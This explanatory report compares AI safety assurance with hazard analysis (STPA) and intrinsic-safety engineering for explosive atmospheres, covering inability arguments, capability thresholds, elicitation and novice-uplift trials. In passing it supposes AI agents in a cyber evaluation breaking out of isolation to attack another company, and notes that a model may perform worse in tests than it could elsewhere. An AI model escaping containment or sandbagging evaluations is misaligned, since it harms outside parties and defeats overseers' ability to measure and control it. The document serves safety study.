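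In 2025, Mylius found that the companies developing the most capable models mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks, but no systematic method of identifying hazards. He recommends STPA partly because these companies combine many safeguards, such as input filters, output monitors and identity checks. Engineers who examine each one separately may not notice how the safeguards interact.

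Mylius suggests that a company start with one or two people analysing a single threat. Someone who works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks, and later analyses could reuse much of the first one. Mylius accepts that developers may find STPA slow and subjective, and he does not claim that no other method would work. His proposed pilot would record the resources it used and any new hazards it found, which would give developers better evidence than they have now.

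### Can language models do the analysis?

A developer with thousands of uses to analyse might want an AI to do the work. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine language models against hazard analyses that certified engineers had produced for carmakers. All the cases concerned one malfunction, unintended drive force, in different traffic situations. These cases should be much easier to analyse than a chatbot, because the car's use and the fault are both fixed.

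The models were good at identifying who was at risk but poor at explaining how the malfunction would lead to danger, where the best score was 0.2 out of 1. They were also poor at assigning automotive safety integrity levels, where the best score was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. In 14.9% of the cases to which the engineers had assigned a safety level, the models classified the malfunction as needing only ordinary quality management. A carmaker that accepted these answers would give dangerous malfunctions no special treatment. The share of such answers rose to 41% when the researchers prompted the models to write out their reasoning first.

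*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that guides a language model through STPA. For every command, the model must fill in all four types of unsafe control action or explain why one does not apply, so it cannot skip rows. But the model also writes the list of commands, and if it omits a command, the tool creates no rows for it.

Tetteh and colleagues warn that without such guidance, AI tools may cite safety standards that don't exist or write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". When they used their tool to analyse itself, two strong models together recovered all eight rules the researchers had derived for governing such tools, while a weaker pair recovered three. This comparison does not show how many hazards the tool would miss in a hospital. A language model could save time by drafting the hospital's tables,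 but a doctor and a pharmacist would still need to check them and look for missing rows.

### Fixed lists of severe risks

Developers' frameworks start from a short list of severe harms rather than from a model's uses. The list gives developers specific questions to test, such as whether a model can help someone without training make a dangerous pathogen, and focuses their limited time on the worst outcomes. Mylius agrees that if a developer has already identified hazards of particular concern, it should concentrate on preventing them before trying to cover every hazard.

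The drawback is that the developer may never look for other hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit for concentrating on existential risks from malicious users. They describe societal harms that can occur without malice, such as workers doing their jobs worse because they rely on mediocre AI. They also point to the ordinary infrastructure that delivers AI to customers, where a faulty update could affect users worldwide at once.

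The two approaches have different gaps:

| Possible harm | Would a fixed list include it? | Would an analysis of the control structure find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chat user gets help with a biological weapon | Yes | Only if the analysts think of this use |
| A discharge note lists a drug that doctors have stopped | No | Yes, if the hospital does the analysis |
| A filter stays off after an update | No, unless someone asks how a listed harm could happen | Yes, if the developer does the analysis |
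| Mediocre AI writing gradually makes people distrust institutions | Usually not | Probably not, because no single command causes it |

A developer can combine the approaches, because STPA also starts from a list, in its case a list of losses. The developer could include the severe harms as losses, then search for ways its staff, safeguards and models might together allow each one. Mylius adds that the search could show where a capability threshold is needed, which is wherever a safeguard works only while the model cannot do something.

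### When the test is the hazard

Even a harm on the list can come from a source nobody is checking. Suppose a developer tests how well its AI agents can break into computers. It isolates the agents from outside networks, but some of them get through a weakness in the barrier and attack another company's systems.

The developer's list of severe risks may already include cyber attacks. But a list of what a model might do after release does not prompt anyone to ask whether testing the model could cause such an attack. A hazard analysis of the finished product has the same gap if it excludes the developer's own tests.

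An analysis of the evaluation itself would include the staff who start and stop it, the scoring software, all the agents together, the barriers around them and the companies outside. A standard question in this kind of analysis is what happens if staff stop the evaluation too late. They could do so if they saw the agents' scores but not their activity beyond the barrier, and the first warning might then come from a company the agents were attacking.

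The developer in this example considered some of the danger, since it tried to isolate the agents. But engineers who treat isolation as the edge of the system have little reason to ask what the agents could do beyond it. If they draw the boundary wider, the isolation counts as another part of the system that can fail.

### Who should do the analysis?

The hospital has to analyse the discharge notes, because only the hospital knows its wards, its records and how much time its doctors have. The developer has to analyse its own training, tests, filters and updates, and the severe harms that a user could cause without any surrounding system. The developer of a public chatbot has to do both jobs, but can finish only the part about its own operations.

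Some hazards can be identified only if the developer and the hospital share information. Suppose the developer adds a filter that removes text about lethal doses, not knowing that the hospital treats people who have taken overdoses. A draft for one of these patients might now omit the reason for the admission, and the hospital doesn't know about the filter that would cause this.

The developer therefore needs to tell the hospital what its filters block, what errors it has found in the model and which uses it has tested. It also needs to announce each update early enough for the hospital to retest its old cases. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend giving such documentation to direct customers and to the people who use the products those customers build.

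In return, the hospital needs to tell the developer what it uses the model for, which behaviour it depends on and what goes wrong, with patients' details removed. If a doctor notices that a draft leaves out an overdose, the developer can then correct the filter and warn every other hospital that uses the model.

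## How does intrinsic safety show that equipment cannot ignite a gas?

A hospital and a developer can look only for hazards that somebody thinks of, even if they share everything they know. An argument that a system lacks something the harm requires, called an inability argument, depends less on people imagining each hazard.

The best-developed example is intrinsic safety, a way of designing electrical equipment for places where the air may contain explosive gas, such as refineries and coal mines. Engineers keep the energy in a circuit so low that neither a spark nor a hot surface can ignite the gas, even after certain parts have failed. A technician can pull apart the circuit's live wires during a gas leak, and the spark will be too weak to ignite the gas. The international standard for intrinsic safety is IEC 60079-11, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres* (2024) reproduces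 its 2023 edition unchanged.

### Bells in a coal mine

On 14 October 1913, an explosion at the Universal Colliery in Senghenydd, Wales, killed 439 miners and a rescuer. Nobody proved the cause, but CEP Magazine, a chemical engineering journal, reports that sparks from electrical equipment are believed to have ignited methane, and names a bell signal as a possible source. In many mines, two bare wires ran along a tunnel to a bell and a battery. A miner rang the bell by laying a file or a knife across the wires. When he removed it, breaking the circuit made a small spark in the open air.

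British law limited the batteries in colliery signalling circuits to 25 volts. *Investigations into a System of Electric Bell Signalling for Use in Collieries* (Watts, 1914) quotes the chemist R. V. Wheeler's conclusion that there would be little risk below that voltage if resistors kept the current under 0.30 amperes. This was too optimistic. The Colliery Guardian's *Electric Signalling in Mines* (1916) summarises later tests in which Wheeler and the engineer W. M. Thornton broke signalling circuits in air containing 8% methane. At 25 volts, 14 of their 17 bells ignited the gas with currents between 0.08 and 0.23 amperes. One bell needed 0.29 amperes to ring but only 0.22 to cause an explosion. Some types were unsafe even at 3 or 4 volts.

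The law had limited the wrong quantity. Thornton (1915), in *A New Battery Signalling Bell*, gave the energy of the spark as

½ L I²,

where I is the current and L is the inductance, which measures how much magnetic energy a coil stores at a given current. A bell contains a large coil, and when the circuit breaks, the coil's energy goes into the spark. The battery's voltage does not appear in the formula.

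Bell makers could therefore keep the 25 volts and deal with the stored energy. One bell had an extra winding to absorb it, and ignited the gas only at 1.14 amperes and 41 volts. The Colliery Guardian (1914) reported that Thornton, in evidence on the disaster, had already described his best method as leaving "a small spark which would not ignite". *Intrinsic Safety Rules OK for Process Instrumentation (Part 1)* (Hutcheon, 1982) dates the first certificate for equipment above ground to 1936 and the first formal standard to 1945.

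### Measuring the dangerous level

IEC 60079-11 sorts gases into groups by how easily they ignite, and each group has a test gas. To check their apparatus, technicians break a circuit containing a standard coil of 95 millihenries. Thornton's formula gives the energy in that coil at the lowest current that has to ignite each gas:

| Group | Test gas | Current (milliamperes) | Energy in the coil (microjoules) |
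|---|---|---|---|
| I, for mines | Methane | 110 | 575 |
| IIA | Propane | 100 | 475 |
| IIB | Ethylene | 65 | 200 |
| IIC | Hydrogen | 30 | 43 |

The standard's own curves give similar figures, with 525 microjoules for mines and 40 for hydrogen. Forty microjoules would lift four milligrams by one metre. Equipment that is safe in a coal mine may therefore be dangerous near a hydrogen pipe.

In the test apparatus, four thin tungsten wires turn about 80 times a minute and scrape across a slotted cadmium disc in a chamber of gas, repeatedly closing and breaking the circuit under test. A direct-current circuit passes if 400 revolutions cause no ignition. Before and after the test, technicians connect a standard coil, which must ignite the gas within 440 revolutions. If it doesn't, the pass does not count, because the wires may be dirty or the gas mixture wrong.

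If 400 revolutions pass without an ignition, the rule of three puts the chance of ignition below about 1 in 130 per revolution. That would be weak evidence of safety if technicians tested the real circuit, so they test a more dangerous version. They normally apply a safety factor of 1.5 by raising the current by half or, if a capacitor stores the energy, the voltage by half. Stored energy is proportional to the square of the current or voltage, so the test circuit stores 2.25 times as much.

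Engineers can also check a simple circuit against tables based on a large number of these tests. For a 28-volt circuit that contains only resistance, the limit in hydrogen is 180 milliamperes, or 120 with the safety factor. In methane, the limits are 773 and 515. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the tables are based on the probability of ignition, so a circuit that meets them might still ignite gas in the apparatus. In an intrinsic safety claim, "cannot" therefore means that ignition would be very unlikely even with the safety factor applied.

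Engineers check heat separately, because a part can get hot enough to ignite gas without a spark. They measure or calculate how hot each exposed surface could become. For wiring, they can often rely on a power limit: wiring that gives off no more than 1.3 watts in surroundings of up to 40°C is cool enough for class T4. This class covers gases that ignite only above 135°C.

### Which faults must the circuit survive?

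A circuit that is safe when it works may become dangerous when a part fails. The standard has three levels of protection, and the choice among them depends on how often gas is likely to be present.

| Level | Faults that the assessor applies | Safety factor for sparks | Where gas is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ia | Up to two | 1.5 with no fault or one, 1.0 with two | Continuously or for long periods |
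| ib | Up to one | 1.5 | Sometimes in normal operation |
| ic | None | 1.0 | Rarely and briefly |

These numbers refer only to faults in parts that meet the standard's rules for construction and rating. If one fault causes another, the two count as one. When assessing sparks, the assessor assumes that any number of the other parts have failed at once, in the worst combination. The assessor must also assume the worst supply voltage, temperature and load within the stated limits.

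Assessors do not estimate how likely these faults are. The 2023 edition makes explicit that they cannot use failure rates to judge semiconductors, so they treat a diode that fails once in a thousand years the same as one that fails every month. For the shutdown valve in a chemical plant, by contrast, the failure rate was the main input to the calculation.

The method still depends on some parts being reliable. Assessors may assume that a suitable type of resistor, generally used at no more than two-thirds of its rating, will not fail in a way that lets more current through. The following example relies on that assumption.

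### A 28-volt barrier

Suppose a control room powers a pressure transmitter in an area where hydrogen may leak. Engineers fit a barrier in the line before the line leaves the safe area. The barrier contains a fuse, diodes connected to earth and a 300-ohm resistor. Normally the diodes do nothing. If a fault puts mains voltage on the control room's side, the diodes hold the voltage at 28 volts and carry the excess current to earth until the fuse blows.

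The largest current flows if the two wires touch beyond the barrier:

28 / 300 = 0.093 amperes, or 93 milliamperes.

With the safety factor, this becomes 140 milliamperes, which is below the hydrogen limit of 180.

The greatest power does not occur at the same moment. When the wires touch, there is no voltage between them, so they deliver no power to the transmitter. When nothing is connected, there is no current. Between these extremes, the voltage falls in a straight line as the current rises, and the product of the two is greatest halfway along:

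14 × 0.0467 ≈ 0.65 watts.

This is a quarter of the maximum voltage times the maximum current, the formula given in Electro-Sensors' *I.S. Control Drawing*.

The resistor cannot limit energy that has already passed it. A long cable acts as a capacitor, which charges slowly through the resistor but can release its energy all at once in a spark. For hydrogen at 28 volts, the standard's table allows 0.083 microfarads with the safety factor. For inductance, the engineers can use the 40-microjoule figure and the increased current of 140 milliamperes:

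L = 2 × 0.00004 / 0.14² ≈ 0.004 henries, or 4 millihenries.

Electro-Sensors publishes the limits for a transmitter. In a hypothetical installation, the transmitter connects to the barrier through 150 metres of cable, and each metre adds 200 picofarads of capacitance and 1 microhenry of inductance.

| Quantity | Barrier | Transmitter and cable | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Supplies at most 28 V | Transmitter accepts 30 V | Met |
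| Current | Supplies at most 93 mA | Transmitter accepts 100 mA | Met |
| Power | Supplies at most 0.65 W | Transmitter accepts 0.75 W | Met |
| Capacitance | Allows 0.083 µF | 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 µF | Met |
| Inductance | Allows about 4 mH | 0 + 0.15 = 0.15 mH | Met |

Pepperl+Fuchs' *Control Drawing* (2013) calls this approach the "entity concept". It lets engineers connect equipment from different manufacturers even if nobody has examined the combination. The people who certified the transmitter did not need to know what would be in the control room, because the barrier limits what can reach the transmitter, and a few numbers describe those limits.

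### Two changes that void the claim

Suppose the owner moves the transmitter and extends the cable to 400 metres. The cable now adds 0.08 microfarads, and the total of 0.11 exceeds the limit of 0.083. The circuit no longer meets the standard, though it would probably not ignite anything. Without a safety factor, the hydrogen table allows 0.11 microfarads up to about 37.5 volts, so the margin has fallen from at least 1.5 to 1.34.

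A more dangerous change looks just as harmless. A technician wants more current for the transmitter and joins the outputs of two identical barriers. Their resistors are now in parallel, which halves the resistance to 150 ohms, and the maximum current becomes

28 / 150 = 0.187 amperes, or 187 milliamperes.

This exceeds the hydrogen limit of 180 even with no safety factor. The maximum power doubles to 1.3 watts, which is also too much for the transmitter. Yet each barrier on its own still matches its certificate.

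A certificate from the testing body CML covers the parallel connection as a separate case. For one 14.7-volt model with two channels, connecting the channels in parallel raises the maximum current from 150 to 300 milliamperes and cuts the safety factor in hydrogen from 9.8 to 4.9. That model started with a large safety margin, unlike the barrier in the example.

### Five conditions for a sound inability argument

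The argument for the original circuit is strong because it meets five conditions. An inability argument about anything else, including an AI model, would need to meet some equivalent of each.

1. The harm requires one known physical quantity, and the limits apply to that quantity.
2. Someone has measured the dangerous level independently of the equipment.
3. The equipment stays below that level under the worst specified faults.
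4. The limits cover every connection through which more of the quantity could arrive.
5. Nobody changes the equipment or its connections without checking the limits again.

Intrinsic safety limits the electrical energy that can reach the gas as a spark or as heat. This does not show that equipment cannot ignite the gas if energy can also come from a source that the engineers did not limit. For example, some gas detectors contain a catalyst that makes gas react on its surface, and the reaction produces heat. The 2023 edition of the standard no longer accepts intrinsic safety as protection for these catalysts in hydrogen, because tests showed that they can ignite it with no electrical stimulus.

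Because the thresholds are measured independently, a barrier's manufacturer cannot make its product pass by choosing a convenient one. Another laboratory can repeat the hydrogen tests without seeing the barrier. But the measurements are for gas mixed with ordinary air. In some tests, technicians obtain the 1.5 safety factor by adding oxygen to the mixture, which lowers the standard coil's igniting current in hydrogen from 30 milliamperes to 20. An oxygen leak in the plant could therefore eliminate the whole margin.

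The assessor also allows for only a limited number of faults. A broken diode in the barrier may go unnoticed, because the diodes do nothing in normal operation. If nobody replaces the barrier, more faults can accumulate until they exceed that number.

### Installation and modification

Most of what can go wrong with the last two conditions happens at the plant, after certification. If a fitter forgets the barrier's earth wire, the diodes cannot divert the excess current. If damaged insulation lets a mains cable touch the transmitter's wires beyond the barrier, the mains current bypasses the barrier. Someone may also fit a barrier meant for a less easily ignited gas. MTL, a barrier manufacturer, explains that connecting a IIB barrier to a IIC transmitter makes the whole circuit IIB. Someone who read only the transmitter's label could still think it was safe in hydrogen.

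Maintenance can cause a spark that the assessment did not cover. Some barriers have replaceable fuses, and Pepperl+Fuchs' *Control Drawing* (2019) warns workers not to change a fuse while the circuit is live unless they know that the location is not hazardous.

The transmitter would still measure the pressure correctly after most of these mistakes, so the operators would have no reason to suspect them. To find them, an inspector would have to compare the installed circuit with the drawings, including the type and length of the cable.

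The standard makes some mistakes harder to make. Manufacturers must seal or enclose a barrier so that nobody can repair the parts on which safety depends. They must provide for a sturdy earth connection, such as two separate wires or one thick one. Any colour used to mark intrinsically safe terminals must be light blue, and the instructions must state the electrical limits. But somebody at the plant still has to read the instructions, keep the drawings up to date and approve each change. The claim that the installed circuit cannot ignite hydrogen therefore depends partly on process assurance, even though the claim about the barrier rests mostly on physics.

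The claim also covers only ignition. An intrinsically safe pressure transmitter can still stick at its last reading, and a vessel could burst as a result. The argument depends on low energy, which rules out many uses, since 0.65 watts can power a transmitter but not a pump. Engineers have to protect the pump another way, such as with a casing strong enough to contain an explosion.

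## How do developers argue that an AI model cannot cause serious harm?

A developer can argue that an AI model is safe to release because it is too weak to help anyone cause severe harm. According to *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a page from the UK government's AI Security Institute, people make this argument implicitly whenever they use tests of a model's abilities to show that it is safe.

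An inability argument claims that a model could not cause serious harm even if someone removed every safeguard, as can happen when the developer publishes the model's weights. A developer who relies on filters or monitoring to stop dangerous requests is making a control argument instead. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two reasons a robber won't steal a diamond: he is an infant who can't walk yet (inability), or he is in jail (control).

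### From a harm to a test score

Nobody can safely test whether a model could help to bring down a power grid, so developers test something related. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the steps for cyber attacks:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | A cyber attack does unacceptable damage to critical national infrastructure |
| Route | A "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit a weakness in an infrastructure operator's software |
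| Ability | The model can raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice |
| Test tasks | One set of exercises in finding weaknesses and another in exploiting them |
| Result | The scores stay below those of an apprentice |

The exercises are "capture the flag" problems, in which the solver has to extract a hidden string of characters from a computer system. They are easy to score because the solver either finds the string or doesn't.

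Developers design the tests by working down the table, then argue in the opposite direction, from test results to harm. If the model fails the exercises, it lacks the ability. If it lacks the ability, it can't open the route. If it can't open any route, the harm is no more likely than before. Each inference needs its own support. The exercises must resemble real attacks closely enough that a model that fails them would probably fail at a real attack too, and the list of routes must include every important one. Clymer and colleagues warn that the list could be difficult to justify. The developer's red team, the people who look for ways to misuse the model, will inevitably miss some routes, so the developer has to argue that the team is about as good at finding them as real attackers would be.

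Goemans and colleagues keep the list short by concentrating on the easiest routes, because a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This is reasonable if tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models, but a model might write good attack code and still fail at a routine step that a novice could manage.

Another problem is that nobody can write test tasks for attacks unlike any seen before. Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the argument when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. That part of the case depends on the developer detecting and responding to attacks, rather than on the model being unable to help carry them out. Goemans and colleagues also point out that the harm could come too fast for the developer to detect or respond to, and that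 a developer has strong commercial reasons not to switch off its product.

They call the template a proof of concept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a similar sketch, with a warning that such a case might not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems.

### Why developers set thresholds on ability

Other industries often set limits on risk itself, as aviation does for catastrophic failures. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. Clymer and colleagues define an AI safety case in similar terms, and give 0.1% as an example of the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe during a period of use. But a score on a set of exercises can't be converted into such a probability.

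Developers use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which they must add safeguards or stop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a limit on risk would be better in principle, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to depend on one. There are few past incidents, and the worst outcomes are rare. The relevant knowledge is also divided between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

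A model's capabilities are easier to test than the risk it poses, but the risk also depends on how many malicious people have access to the model, how skilled they are, and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues propose that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace the paths from a model to the harm, and set the threshold at the level of capability where the risk would become too high.

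Suppose, for illustration, that society would accept an extra chance of one in 10,000 per year of a certain attack, and that 100 people a year would seriously attempt it with the model's help. The model may then add at most one in a million to each person's chance of success, because

100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001.

If 1,000 people would try, the limit for each is ten times stricter. The developer also has to decide which test score corresponds to an extra chance of one in a million, and no feasible experiment could detect so small a change. The developer might publish only a threshold that the model must not give a novice substantial help. That threshold would still depend on guesses about the number of attackers and the value of the help, but readers could no longer see those guesses.

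This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They also criticise companies for mostly asking whether a capability could lead to a disaster, not how likely that is. This can make a threshold needlessly strict, or too lax if there are more attackers than the company expected.

The EU's AI Act uses a third kind of threshold, the amount of computation used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues regard this as a rough first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

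### Is ability like energy?

The argument that a circuit is intrinsically safe depends on knowing which physical quantity causes the danger, measuring the level at which it becomes dangerous, assuming worst-case faults, limiting every connection, and controlling later changes. An argument that an AI model cannot cause serious harm can meet these conditions only partly, and it meets some much better than others.

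Engineers can measure the energy a spark needs to ignite a gas in joules, but a model's ability has no such unit. An attack on a power company may require software knowledge, planning, persistence and network access, and the attacker can supply whatever the model lacks. A model that is useless to a beginner may save an expert months of work.

The comparison with a current too low to cause ignition works best when a route to harm has a bottleneck. For example, if a certain kind of attacker can't write working attack code without help, and the model can't write it either, the attacker can't use that route. The attacker may still find another route that doesn't need the code, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password.

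A model also has no equivalent of the barrier's 300-ohm resistor, which engineers put there to keep the circuit weak. Anyone can calculate the maximum current from the drawing. AI developers usually try to make a model as capable as they can, then test it to find out what it still can't do.

The dangerous level is also hard to measure. Laboratories found the igniting current for hydrogen by igniting hydrogen, but nobody will let volunteers attack a power grid to find out how much help is dangerous. Goemans and colleagues suggest having non-experts and apprentices attempt the same exercises with only an internet search, and using the apprentices' typical score as the threshold. The comparison with intrinsic safety holds fairly well here, because the measurement doesn't depend on the model and another laboratory could repeat it. But the score doesn't measure how much damage an apprentice could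 do.

The choice of tasks is a weaker part of the argument. A barrier's manufacturer does not control how easily hydrogen ignites, but an AI developer under pressure to release a model may prefer tasks that the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues recommend that outsiders check the choice of tasks. Tasks can also make a model look more useful than it is. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) warns that existing biology tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, and so may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

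### Drawing out the best performance

The assessor of a circuit assumes the worst combination of specified faults. The nearest equivalent for a model is elicitation, testers' attempt to draw out its best performance. A model that fails when asked a plain question may succeed if the tester words the question better, gives the model a web browser, or adds scaffolding, which is software that lets it work through a problem in many steps.

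Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the task. In the standard method, described by Clymer and colleagues, the red team performs the test tasks itself, trains the model on a record of that work, and tests the model again. If the model still fails, it has probably not just misunderstood the question. But fine-tuning can miss an ability too. The examples may be too few or too similar, the training may not work properly, or the model may be able to do the task in a way the examples do not show. A model may also perform worse in a test than it could elsewhere.

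*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gives a small illustration of how much the question can matter. The researchers gave five AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked what to do next. The best agent met only 41% of the grading criteria on average, but one-sentence hints showed that the agents had knowledge they had not used. The researchers work for the small company that built the test, and each agent attempted only 20 tasks, once each. Still, someone who saw only the original scores could easily have concluded that the agents lacked this knowledge.

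Goemans and colleagues argue that testers should work harder to elicit a model's capabilities when the likely attacker is more skilled. Light elicitation may be enough for a route to harm that only beginners would take. For a capable attacker, testers should keep improving the prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. Even this may fall short of what a hostile state could do, since the state might have a secret collection of software vulnerabilities to train the model on.

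The comparison with intrinsic safety is weakest on this condition. A circuit's assessor finishes after checking a fixed set of faults, whereas someone testing a model stops when they run out of ideas or the improvements become small, and may never have tried the prompt that works.

### Tools, other models and later changes

A barrier's certificate lists how much capacitance and inductance an engineer may safely connect to it. A model's developer can't give a similar list for tools, because nobody knows how to quantify the ability a tool adds.

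Tools and equipment can add a lot to what a model can do. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it designed more than 36,000 experiments on making a protein cheaply. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the biggest improvement came after the team gave the model access to the internet, a computer and data-analysis tools. The team improved two of the biological ingredients at the same time, so it is unclear how much the tools contributed. The laboratory also made an important difference, because machines carried out the experiments and the project did not depend on anyone's pipetting skill.

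Models can also do more together than alone. Two 28-volt barriers connected in parallel exceed the hydrogen limit, although each matches its own certificate. Similarly, a person might take a plan from one model and use another to correct the plan's mistakes. Tests of each model alone would not reveal what the two can do together. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can choose which tools it offers and test the model with them, but it can't control what a user does with the answers.

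Changes after release are harder to control in a model than in a barrier. A sealed barrier never gains energy, but people can get more out of a model without changing its weights. For example, Clymer and colleagues cite the discovery that language models do much better on many problems if they write out their reasoning. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can also fine-tune the model for a new purpose.

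A developer that keeps the weights secure can watch for such advances, repeat the tests and withdraw the model if necessary. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how safety-critical industries keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of use. A developer that has published the weights can still update its safety case, but it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

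The other protection is a margin of safety. If a model can't complete even a much easier version of the dangerous task, a modest improvement in scaffolding probably won't make it dangerous. This resembles the factor of 1.5 in intrinsic safety, except that task difficulty has no scale on which to define such a factor. The AI Security Institute advises placing less confidence in an inability argument the closer a model's results are to the threshold.

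Clymer and colleagues think this argument can be strong for a weak model, such as the early language model GPT-2, but expect it to fail for very useful models. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably also have some dangerous abilities. Its developer would need safeguards that work even though the model is capable of harm, just as the owner of a pump that needs too much power for intrinsic safety must protect it another way.

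### Fifty failed attempts

Suppose that testers let a model attempt a dangerous task 50 times, and it fails every time. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its chance of success is

3 / 50 = 0.06, or 6% per attempt.

The true chance might be far lower. But suppose that it is 1%. The model would then fail all 50 attempts about 61% of the time, so the test would probably not detect it. If users made 1,000 attempts after release, the chance of at least one success would be

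1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996.

They should expect about ten successes. To be 95% confident that 1,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing even one success, the testers would need about 58,000 failures in a row. That may be practical if a computer can set and score the task, but not if each attempt takes a person several weeks.

A real attack has many steps, so success on one task is not enough to cause harm. If an attack has four steps, each with a 6% chance of success, the chance of completing all four in one go is 0.06⁴, or about one in 77,000. But if the attacker can see whether a step has worked and repeat it until it does, he needs on average only about 17 attempts per step, or 67 altogether. Software often gives attackers this feedback within seconds. In biology, a failed step may take weeks and leave few clues about why it failed.

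These calculations also wrongly assume that the test attempts are a random sample of the attempts real users would make. Testers choose the tasks and the wording, and they learn little from 50 runs of one prompt about a prompt that nobody has tried. Some real users will be more inventive than the testers, and many will be less inventive. The 6% bound therefore applies only to the tasks and wording the testers chose.

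In intrinsic safety testing, technicians give the circuit more energy than it would have in use, so the argument doesn't rely on the number of trials. AI testers can similarly give the model an easier task or extra help, such as a partly finished solution. If the model still fails, that is much better evidence that it can't do the real task than 50 failures at the real task would be. However, the technicians have good reason from physics to think that less energy makes ignition less likely, while AI testers have only their judgement that the real task is harder for the model than the one it failed.

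### Trials with real people

A more direct approach is to test whether people with a model achieve more than people without one. Researchers call the difference uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions.

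Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

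The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% to succeed without models and 40% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is weak evidence that the models gave no help.

Other results suggest that the models gave some help. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. The researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that participants with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task as those without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end is the useful figure for an inability argument, because it suggests that these models did not make novices more than about 2.6 times as likely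 to succeed. The trial can't show whether society could accept the risk from an increase that large.

One novice in 15 completed the core tasks using only the internet. So a claim that a model "cannot" help novices do this can mean only that the model adds little to what they could do without it. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so real success rates without help should be lower.

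Models of the same generation helped much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical experiments. A developer who tested a model only on computer-based tasks could therefore overestimate how much it helps in a laboratory.

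Human trials can also underestimate what a model makes possible. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because later users may be more skilled and have better tools.

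Later models may also make fewer mistakes. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials for assembling DNA, but many of them had requested wrong materials too. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Twelve of the 29 succeeded (41%). Comparing those 12 with all 56 had made a lack of practical skill seem to be the main obstacle. The other 27 might have failed at the bench anyway, but they had already chosen the wrong materials or method, and the models had often given them bad advice.

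Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They have not shown that novices would now succeed more often, which would take another trial. But their finding affects how long developers can rely on an inability argument based on the first trial. Novices' lack of practical skill might remain a barrier through several generations of models that only give advice, but better training can remove a model's errors within months.

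Trials of this length can easily fall behind the release of new models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues gave them to the participants partway through. They published their results six months after the last session. A developer that relied on a similar trial would probably be releasing a model that none of the participants had used.

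## What happened when AI models reached the capability thresholds?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy without waiting for a trial with novices. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections included filters against requests for such help and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had ruled out this level of capability in earlier models but could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had reached it.

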